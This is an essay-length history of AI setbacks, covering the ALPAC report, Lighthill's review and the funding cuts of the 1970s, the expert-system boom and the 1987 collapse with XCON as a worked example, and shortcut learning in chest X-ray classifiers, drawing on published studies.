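The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about ten years and wanted advice on it. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them, led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

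The evidence in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) includes a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. Readers worked from the same Russian documents in three English versions: an ordinary human translation, raw output from the US Air Force's translation machine, and the same output after a human editor had corrected it. Compared with readers of the human translation, the others did worse by these amounts:

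| | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output, physics | −10% | −21% | −29% |
| Raw output, earth sciences | −16% | −21% | −25% |
| Edited output, physics | −3% | −11% | −13% |
| Edited output, earth sciences | −5% | −11% | −23% |

The raw output was usable but tiring to read. When one of the systems that ALPAC sampled could not select a single meaning, it printed several, so a sentence about the safety of space flights ended in "safe/not dangerous/secure". Editing fixed this but eliminated any saving. Georgetown's project had turned to human editors in 1962, after eight years of work, and the edited translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human translations.

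ALPAC also asked whether machine translation was needed. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on all translation. The committee could not see why agencies should spend large sums to mechanise a small, depressed trade with fewer than 5,000 workers. Even a much better program would have saved little money, so this objection to machine translation did not depend on any limit to what computers could do.

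The committee recommended less support for short-term work on translation and more for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Some reviewers of the report feared that readers would notice only the first recommendation. Pierce therefore added a statement proposing $2.5 to $3 million a year for research at four or five centres. He wanted them to work at a realistic scale because, he wrote, "miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive in the past". The 1954 demonstration was a good example of such a model.

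The reviewers were right to worry, because most of the funded research on language processing had been aimed at full-scale machine translation, as Hutchins (1996) points out, and there was little else to keep the field going. Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC in *Science*, found only a few American institutions with translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

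ALPAC said only that machine translation of general scientific text was not in immediate prospect. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had hired in 1951 to survey the field, had made the stronger claim that no program could have the enormous stock of everyday knowledge needed to interpret some ambiguous words. His example was "The box was in the pen", in a passage about a child who has been looking for his toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel was right that rules of grammar would not be enough. Language models now usually get such sentences right, but they learned the necessary knowledge from text, without anyone entering it by hand.

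### Forecasts by Simon and Minsky

Forecasts for AI as a whole were bolder than Dostert's. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs to prove theorems, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

Simon went further in 1960, writing that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to replace people with machines in every function in organisations. He expected that within a decade computers would match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information. Haigh quotes these forecasts in Communications of the ACM and remarks that researchers in computer graphics and databases also made optimistic predictions in those years, which they eventually surpassed.

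Minsky was vaguer about dates. In his book *Computation* (1967) he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, but Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

### Lighthill's three categories

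In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, to survey AI from the outside. The survey took him two months. According to Haigh, the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. The council published the survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which therefore contains much of the case against Lighthill as well as his own.

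He sorted the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** programs meant to replace people at a specific task, such as reading printed characters, translating or working out the structure of a chemical.
- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system:** models of the brain and of psychological processes, which researchers can compare with experiments.
- **B, building robots, or the "bridge":** machines and programs that imitate human abilities such as coordinating hand and eye or solving puzzles, without doing a useful job. Lighthill counted chess programs here, too.

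Lighthill thought A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, although both had disappointed the people working in them. B was meant to connect the other two, and he thought it was failing. If so, "artificial intelligence" named two unrelated subjects, and he expected them to separate over the next 25 years.

His main evidence was that the successful programs relied on human knowledge of a particular subject. Dendral, which inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments, did well because its builders had given it a lot of detailed chemistry. Chess programs had reached the level of a good club player thanks to formulas people had devised for judging positions. Programs meant to solve any kind of problem had always disappointed. Lighthill concluded that the intelligence in the successful programs was mostly that of the programmers.

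Lighthill compared this record with letters he had received in 1972 from "able and respected scientists" who thought an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and a machine more intelligent than people by 2000. He reported that most students of the subject thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and they were right. He refused to speculate about anything later, so his report doesn't support the claim that such systems are impossible.

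### The combinatorial explosion in numbers

Lighthill singled out one general cause for the disappointments, which he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by search tries sequences of steps until one reaches the goal. If it has 10 options at each of 10 steps, there are 10 billion (10¹⁰) sequences. A computer that checks a million a second checks them all in just under three hours. With 20 steps there are 10²⁰ sequences, and the same computer needs about 3 million years. A machine a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

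The standard remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding which options are worth trying. If the program keeps only the two most promising options at each step, 20 steps give 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, which take one second to try. But the heuristic may discard the solution. If it keeps the right option 90% of the time, the chance that it does so at all 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

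In games, alpha-beta pruning, one of the results that Michie listed in the field's defence, reduces the search without leading to a worse move. Suppose a chess program has found that one move guarantees at least a draw. If it then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to a second move, it can drop that move without looking at the opponent's other replies. With 10 options at each of 10 steps, and the moves examined in the best possible order, the program needs to look at only 199,999 of the 10 billion final positions. At 20 steps, the best case rises to about 20 billion. Pruning roughly doubles how far ahead a program can look, but the number of positions it must examine still grows exponentially.

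### The replies

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, objected that Lighthill presented the combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, he replied that researchers had known about it from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. So he and Lighthill agreed on the mathematics but differed over whether researchers would keep finding better ways to cut down the search.

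McCarthy's larger complaint was that the three categories left out the subject's own scientific purpose, which was to study how information and problem-solving are structured, whether in a brain or a machine. Playing chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead, whatever the player is made of. Michie made a similar point by comparing robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test ideas in aerodynamics and which nobody would call the link between aircraft and birds. He saw robots as test equipment for a theory of intelligence that was still primitive. He also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one.

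These replies show that category B had a purpose, but they do less to show that it was succeeding, as McCarthy acknowledged. He criticised colleagues who got a computer to do something new and reported it without explaining how the program worked. He also criticised inventors of general schemes for publishing predictions with specific dates, which had failed. He judged the field "only moderately successful", progressing faster than most social sciences and slower than many physical ones. He mentioned a £250 bet that chess programs would improve on amateur play by 1978. He lost it that year, when the chess master David Levy beat the best program available.

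In Britain the Lighthill report caused a loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade. Research went on at a few universities, but the next major national programme was Alvey, which followed a review in 1982.

### Why the American laboratories lost money

Lighthill's influence on American funding is much less certain. Through the 1960s, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) provided most of the money for AI at MIT and Stanford. It supported well-connected groups without formal competition or demands for specific results. Three things then went wrong for these laboratories at around the same time.

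In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research directly related to military needs. Haigh gives the date as 1973, for legislation that explicitly applied this limit to ARPA. Congress acted out of concern, during the Vietnam War, about military influence on universities. The law would have restricted open-ended research at MIT and Stanford even if every forecast about AI had come true.

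DARPA was also disappointed by its speech-understanding programme, a five-year effort begun in 1971 that it hoped would produce a system able to take spoken commands from a pilot. The most successful system, Harpy at Carnegie Mellon University, came close to the programme's formal targets in 1976. But Harpy relied on a stored network of all the sentences it might hear, so speakers had to keep to permitted word orders. DARPA did not fund a successor. The 1976 demonstrations are hard to reconcile with a popular account in which DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974.

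The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a third explanation to the writer Daniel Crevier. He said researchers had promised DARPA too much and felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. Some officials lost patience and decided to teach them a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing. This is one insider's recollection from years later, but it fits the published forecasts. The mechanism does not depend on the pace of research, because even a laboratory making steady progress falls further behind its promises if they grow faster.

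### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh argues that the "first AI winter" is a story told by the people who lost the money. The big contracts had only ever gone to a few institutions, whose researchers and graduates later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs and textbooks. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh says that the seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977 had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford.

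For the rest of the field, Haigh looked at membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Membership doubled between 1969 and 1973, then nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, growing about 23% a year in what histories describe as the coldest part of the winter. The ACM itself grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, so SIGART's growth did not simply reflect that of the computing profession. He adds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, but this is weaker evidence because critics of AI also use the phrase.

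The membership figures are evidence against a general collapse of interest, but they don't measure funding. If total funding had stayed level while the number of researchers rose in line with SIGART's membership, funding per researcher would have fallen by almost two thirds. A scientist who remembered the 1970s as a time of rejected proposals and a historian who found rapid growth could then both be right.

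Of the four measures of a winter, research money did fall in the cases usually cited: American machine translation after 1966, Edinburgh after 1973, and the laboratories that had depended on DARPA. Nobody seems to have a total for the whole field. The number of people interested in AI grew. Revenue could hardly collapse, because there were almost no products to sell, and Haigh thinks this was perhaps the most important reason AI was so exposed to the decisions of a few agencies. Technical results are the hardest to judge. Complexity theory had ended hopes of a general shortcut through search problems, while researchers turned to representing knowledge in programs, with some success. It is therefore misleading to call the period a winter for the whole field, although the word fairly describes what happened to several institutions.

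### Programs that searched and programs that learned

This episode provides very little support for the sceptical argument about pattern matching. In Haigh's account, search was the core technique of AI from the 1960s to the 1990s. The programs that ALPAC and Lighthill criticised mostly searched through possibilities or manipulated symbols by rules that people had written. They did not learn from examples. The perceptron did learn from examples, but it lost its funding separately and for other reasons.

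In 1973 both sides treated pattern recognition as something computers lacked. Lighthill listed it among a human chess player's advantages over a machine. McCarthy thought programs would not reach master level until they could recognise the patterns of position and play that make up "chess ideas".

Lighthill also briefly discussed machines that learned. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and that a program could learn to recognise spoken words from examples only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. He blamed the combinatorial explosion for this as well. Trained systems have since done both jobs. His objection does not apply to them because training does not search through combinations as a chess program does. A network with 1,000 weights, each of which could take 10 values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, but back-propagation follows the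 slope of the error without listing them.

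## Expert systems and the collapse of 1987

Lighthill had noticed that the successful AI programs of his time relied on detailed knowledge of one subject. In the 1980s an industry grew around that observation, as companies bought and built expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Within a few years the market collapsed. Haigh denies that there was an AI winter in the 1970s but calls this one real in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM).

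### Three rules and one order

The most famous expert system was used at Digital Equipment Corporation, a minicomputer maker. Digital offered customers so many components that most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check every order for missing parts and work out where everything would go. Digital tried and failed to write a conventional program for this, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, so it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His program, first called R1 and later XCON, went into regular use in January 1980. It corrected and completed each order and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together.

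Three invented rules, much simpler than Digital's, show the method:

- Controller rule: if a disk drive has no controller, add a controller board and connect the drive to it.
- Cabinet rule: if there are more boards than slots, add an expansion cabinet with four slots.
- Power rule: if a cabinet has no power supply, add one.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive, a memory board and a main cabinet that has one slot and its own power supply. These facts go into a store called working memory. A separate program, the inference engine, looks for a rule whose condition is true of the facts in working memory, carries out the rule's action and then looks again:

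1. The drive has no controller, so the controller rule adds one. The other two rules don't apply yet, because there is one board for one slot and the only cabinet has power.
2. There are now two boards for one slot, so the cabinet rule adds an expansion cabinet.
3. The new cabinet has no power supply, so the power rule adds one.
4. No rule's condition is true any longer, and the engine stops.

The order has grown from three items to six. No rule refers to another, but each action made the next rule apply. Working from facts to their consequences in this way is called forward chaining. An engineer who wonders why the order includes a second power supply can follow the chain back to the disk drive.

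The engine also never went back to try a different sequence of steps. John McDermott explained in *R1* that his program had enough knowledge of components and their constraints to recognise what to do at each stage. It therefore needed very little search and largely avoided the combinatorial explosion.

"Knowledge engineers" wrote these rules by interviewing specialists and running drafts on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, the best-known promoter of expert systems, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions, and the first version of XCON had 480 rules.

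### What XCON saved and what it cost to maintain

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98%, and Middlesex University puts the saving at $25 million a year. Digital claimed that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year. Some popular histories give $40 million as the total over six years, which would be less than $7 million a year. All these estimates probably come from Digital, which had an interest in a high figure.

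After seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year as Digital's products changed, or roughly 12 every working day. Digital was satisfied with the program's performance but found the program harder and harder to modify, so it designed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

The three invented rules show why maintenance was difficult. Suppose Digital brings out a new controller board that is twice as wide and fills two slots. A customer orders a disk drive, a memory board and a cabinet with two slots, and the controller rule adds the new board. The cabinet rule finds two boards and two slots, so it does nothing. But the boards need three slots, so nobody can assemble the machine. The cabinet rule hasn't changed and is as readable as before, but it depended on the unwritten assumption that every board fills one slot, which is no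 longer true. With three rules, an engineer would soon spot this. With 6,200, there are about 19 million pairs of rules, and a rule's text doesn't show which of the others depend on it.

By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Digital does not seem to have published what this cost. At $100,000 per person, a high figure for the time, it would have been $5.9 million a year, well below the larger estimates of what XCON saved. So XCON probably paid for itself. A company that configured only a few hundred machines a year would have needed many of the same skills but saved far less.

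### The boom

Senator reports that, by the usual estimates, corporations spent about $1 billion on AI in 1985. IBM, General Electric and General Motors developed systems for their own use. New companies such as Teknowledge and Intellicorp offered consulting and "shells", which were inference engines without rules. Peter Hart, a researcher who co-founded one of the start-ups, remembered a new one appearing about once a week. The shells turned out to be a poor product because most of the cost of an expert system lay in acquiring the knowledge, and customers wanted programs that already had it.

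Developers usually wrote expert systems in Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two MIT spin-offs, sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp quickly. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold Lisp machines too.

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason like people. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain responded to Japan with the £350 million Alvey programme.

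The American response came mainly from DARPA, whose Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983. DARPA promised Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle management system. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. Haigh points out that the plan assumed existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers were faster. This assumption was risky because faster hardware lets an inference engine process its rules more quickly, but people still have to write the rules.

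### The panel of 1984

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel discussion on whether expectations had risen too far. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale University chaired the panel, and the speakers included John McDermott, who had written XCON.

Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its vehicles failed, Japan would abandon the Fifth Generation, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would be unable to get money for anything connected with AI and would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He thought even a milder version was unlikely.

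Roger Schank, also of Yale, said on the panel that he was afraid of what big companies would do. They were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who, in many cases, had read one book on the subject. When those groups produced less than expected, he said, the companies' presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. He added that the technology might be perfectly capable of producing results but take more years than anyone had expected, so his warning did not depend on a technical limit. A popular account instead credits Schank and Marvin Minsky with predicting a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, funding would fall, and serious research would end. Minsky was not on the panel, and Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" there.

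Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shake-out among the companies, but also enough successes to keep people interested. He thought government funding would continue and probably grow. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would walk away. He expected them to get something useful, if less than they had hoped for, and to learn what the technology could do.

Someone in the audience then asked for successful expert systems other than XCON. John McDermott named several, including ACE and the Drilling Advisor, but said he did not know how much their owners used them or what they saved. His optimism was reasonable for a company like Digital, but there was little evidence to support it for other companies.

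### When and why the money left

The usual date for the collapse is 1987, which best fits the collapse of the hardware market. That year the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, largely disappeared. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo sold to a much bigger customer base and had become fast enough to run Lisp well, so customers who still wanted expert systems no longer needed a special computer. The most sudden part of the collapse was therefore the result of ordinary competition between computer makers, and it is very weak evidence about the limits of AI.

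DARPA withdrew at about the same time, but for other reasons. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely. At the end of that year DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle. Some of the work had gone well, especially on speech recognition, and DARPA-funded research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon later proved useful. But other projects had disappointed, and the Reagan administration was also cutting budgets. DARPA turned to high-performance numerical computing. In this account, two groups of backers lost patience separately, which is not quite the chain Schank had feared. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without reaching its original goals.

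Brittleness and the cost of maintenance caused a slower decline in the market for expert-system software. Companies had bought programs to replace scarce experts and then had to hire scarce AI specialists to maintain them, at wages the boom had raised. Haigh compares this with relational databases, which also began as a disputed idea in research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. They became standard in companies everywhere and made Oracle rich. The comparison suggests that publicity and high expectations are not enough to cause a collapse if customers can use the product without a team of specialists.

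Brittleness means a program works on the cases its programmers had in mind and fails badly on others. The three rules for computer orders are brittle. If a customer who already owns a machine orders a spare disk drive, the controller rule adds a controller. There is now one board and no slot, so the cabinet rule adds a cabinet, and the power rule adds a power supply. The program has applied each rule correctly, but the order now includes three parts the customer doesn't need.

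Senator adds that expert systems often dealt with only a small part of a professional's work, a problem that better rules would not have solved. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time, so even a program that did it well would save little of it. The ALPAC committee had raised a similar objection to machine translation.

Companies kept using expert systems after investors stopped paying for new ones. The Innovative Applications of AI conference, which began in 1989, at first accepted only systems that were already in use. By Senator's count, the word "expert" appeared in 6 of 30 titles in 1989 and in 8 of 21 in 1991, four years after the Lisp machine market collapsed. It appeared in only 1 of 17 in 1995. The counts are small and may partly reflect fashions in titles, but they suggest that useful systems outlasted the boom by several years.

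The winter in research came later and lasted longer than the commercial collapse. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates it to the 1990s and early 2000s. It may have been less severe outside the United States and Britain. In South Korea, for instance, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Readable rules and brittle programs

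The clearest AI winter so far hit expert systems, whose rules people wrote by hand and an engineer could read and edit. Sceptics predict trouble for the opposite kind of system, one that learns from examples and whose workings nobody can read. The rules in expert systems even had what Marcus finds missing in neural networks, since "a disk drive" in the controller rule can stand for any disk drive, including one that nobody has ordered before.

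Legibility did not prevent the collapse of expert systems or make them cheap to maintain. When thousands of rules interact, reading one of them is not enough to predict what a change will do. But legibility let Digital's staff trace a wrong order to the rules that had produced it, and they kept XCON accurate through thousands of changes a year. Engineers who want to correct a trained network have no such chain of rules to follow. Legibility made it possible to maintain XCON, and the maintenance was probably worth the money to Digital.

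A defender of the sceptical argument can reply that the two technologies share a more important fault. Expert systems fail on cases their developers did not foresee, and trained networks fail on cases their examples do not cover. Either may give the user a confident wrong answer without warning. Customers care about the wrong answer, whichever technology produced it, so there is good reason to think that this brittleness could end another boom.

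The failure of expert systems is a weaker reason to think that learning from examples has a ceiling. If hand-written rules fail in the same way as systems that learn from examples, learning from examples can't be the cause. A more likely cause is that both kinds of system cover only part of the world, in which case it matters how easily each can be extended.

Doug Lenat's Cyc project was the most determined attempt to use hand-written rules to give a program enough everyday knowledge to overcome the brittleness of narrow systems. In the 1980s Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Lenat's vision has not come true. Haigh suggests that building a single consistent body of knowledge may have proved impossible. Developers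 can widen a trained network's coverage by adding examples, without interviewing anyone or writing a rule for each case. This takes much less work, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will handle a case unlike any of its examples.

### What survived

Rule-based programs survived under other names. One business representative at the 1984 panel had said his company was already trying to drop the term "AI". In the 1990s companies called the programs "business logic", and Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products. Rules also became central to network security.

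University departments changed less than the market. Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. But the shortage of grants reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

The loss of faith in hand-written rules left room for other methods. Some expert systems had used arbitrary rules to calculate degrees of confidence in their conclusions. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, replaced these rules with Bayesian networks, which connect beliefs to observations and update the probabilities as new data arrive. He published a book on them in 1988. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots should react directly to their surroundings instead of planning every action in an internal model, and the company he founded with his students sold millions of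 robotic vacuum cleaners.

The change that matters most for the sceptical argument had begun at IBM in the 1970s, when Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group stopped trying to encode linguists' knowledge. Instead, the group used large amounts of text to estimate how likely one word was to follow another, and used those probabilities to decide what a speaker had probably said. Electronic text was scarce, and the group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed for its defence in an antitrust case. By 1984 the group's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Computers soon became much faster, and this time faster hardware was most of what the method needed. Researchers moved towards learning from examples partly because writing the knowledge by hand had failed.

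Some military planning research also survived DARPA's cuts. It led to the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which the American armed forces used to schedule the transport of troops and equipment during the Gulf War of 1991. Histories of AI often repeat the claim that DART saved enough to repay everything DARPA had invested in AI over thirty years. The claim comes from DARPA, which had paid for the program. Better scheduling could plausibly have saved a great deal in an operation of that size, but the full claim remains unproven. Its usual versions give neither DARPA's total spending on AI nor an estimate of what the same transport would have cost without DART, and both are needed to check it. DART went into use about three years after DARPA had cut its AI research, too late to affect that decision.

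## Chest X-ray classifiers and the forecast that radiologists would not be needed

Engineers building an expert system needed specialists who could state their knowledge as rules. Rules for recognising a faint shadow on a lung would be hard to write, but hospitals have hundreds of thousands of X-rays, each with a radiologist's report. Researchers can turn the reports into labels and train a network on the images. This is a simple form of supervised learning, and it has produced some of the best-documented failures of pattern matching as well as one of its clearest successes.

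### How researchers train and score a classifier

A pneumonia classifier takes the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray and gives a score between 0 and 1. Each training X-ray is labelled 1 if the radiologist's report describes signs of pneumonia and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers then test the classifier on patients whose X-rays were not used in training.

The share of correct answers is a poor measure for a rare disease. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a program that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. A doctor who uses the classifier has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering it catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients flagged,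 for every possible threshold.

The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, only 0.4 against 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

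### Three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether such a network still works at a hospital it was not trained on. They reproduced CheXNet, a 2017 model whose developers had claimed that it detected pneumonia as well as radiologists did. Their X-rays came from three American sources:

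| Source | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

A network trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than on new patients from its own hospital, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few for a precise estimate. A network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana.

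The 0.931 overstates how well the network detected disease, which makes the fall look like a breakdown in an unfamiliar place. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. It did better on the combined set because that set includes pairs in which the sick patient comes from one hospital and the healthy patient from the other. The network could rank most of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

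An example with round numbers shows how far this can go. Hospital A has 1,000 X-rays, 340 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B has 3,000, of which 30 have pneumonia. A program ignores the lungs and gives every image with A's marker a score of 1 and every other image 0. There are 370 × 3,630 = 1,343,100 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient:

- In 340 × 2,970 = 1,009,800 pairs, the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, so the order is right.
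- In 340 × 660 + 30 × 2,970 = 313,500 pairs, both are at the same hospital, so the scores tie.
- In 30 × 660 = 19,800 pairs, the sick patient is at B and the healthy one at A, so the order is wrong.

The AUC is (1,009,800 + 156,750) / 1,343,100, or about 0.87. The program classifies 83% of all cases correctly and flags 92% of the pneumonia cases. Yet its AUC within either hospital is exactly 0.5, and it is useless at a third hospital, which has no A marker. When Zech and colleagues sorted their real test images by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861.

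A network can easily find such a marker. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify where an image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. But most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. Another network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the images.

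This does not yet prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue. For that, Zech and colleagues ran an experiment. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. Only the division of the cases between the hospitals differed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
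| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a better predictor of the disease, the network had a higher AUC at the two familiar hospitals and a lower AUC in Indiana. A researcher who tested only on patients from those two hospitals would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana.

The score of 0.815 on Indiana's images, which were not used in training, was still too low for screening. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of cases, the network trained on images from both hospitals caught 38 of Indiana's 39 cases but flagged about 2,900 of the 3,807 images.

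### Shortcuts in other data

Classifiers for COVID-19 had a more extreme version of the same weakness. In 2020 many researchers took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their healthy ones from another, so the source of an image always revealed the diagnosis. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined such classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They used software that highlights influential parts of an image and networks that redraw an X-ray until the classifier changes its answer. In many cases the high-scoring systems relied on shortcuts, according to a summary in *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020), which seems to discuss an early version of the study.

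Chest drains are a subtler example. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers for this condition did worse once the researchers left out the images with drains. Unlike a hospital's metal token, a drain predicts a collapsed lung at every hospital, so testing elsewhere might not expose the fault. But as Zech and colleagues point out, doctors need help with the patient who arrives at an emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain yet.

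Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They argue that standard tests miss shortcuts because researchers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, so any shortcut in the training set is also in the test set. They therefore recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data, as the Indiana images did. In their view, animals learn shortcuts too. In one of their examples, rats seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

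A developer who knows which shortcut to expect can train a classifier not to use it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam usually passes from back to front, but it often passes from front to back when patients are too ill to stand, so its direction is a clue to how ill someone is. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the direction from the classifier's output, and the classifier is penalised when the prediction is right. The resulting classifier did better on another hospital's images than one trained in the ordinary way. The method works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of, and nobody had thought of the inverted colours.

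### Features that people cannot see

Defenders of trained networks have a good reply to part of this criticism. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that a feature can look meaningless to a person and still be a real sign of the right answer. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Many researchers had seen these errors as evidence that networks pick up on noise.

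Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. If each image belongs to one of two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful when the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive, which means that *f* tends to have the same sign as the correct label. A useful feature need not be robust, which requires the average to stay positive even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to every image.

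They then tested whether networks learn from such features:

1. They took photographs, such as one of a dog, and made tiny changes until a trained network answered "cat".
2. They labelled the changed photograph "cat", though any person would still see a dog.
3. They trained a new network from scratch on nothing but photographs altered and labelled like this.
4. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

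The new network did far better than chance. Its training labels looked wrong to people, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on real cats. The patterns were therefore real signs of the category, although people do not see them.

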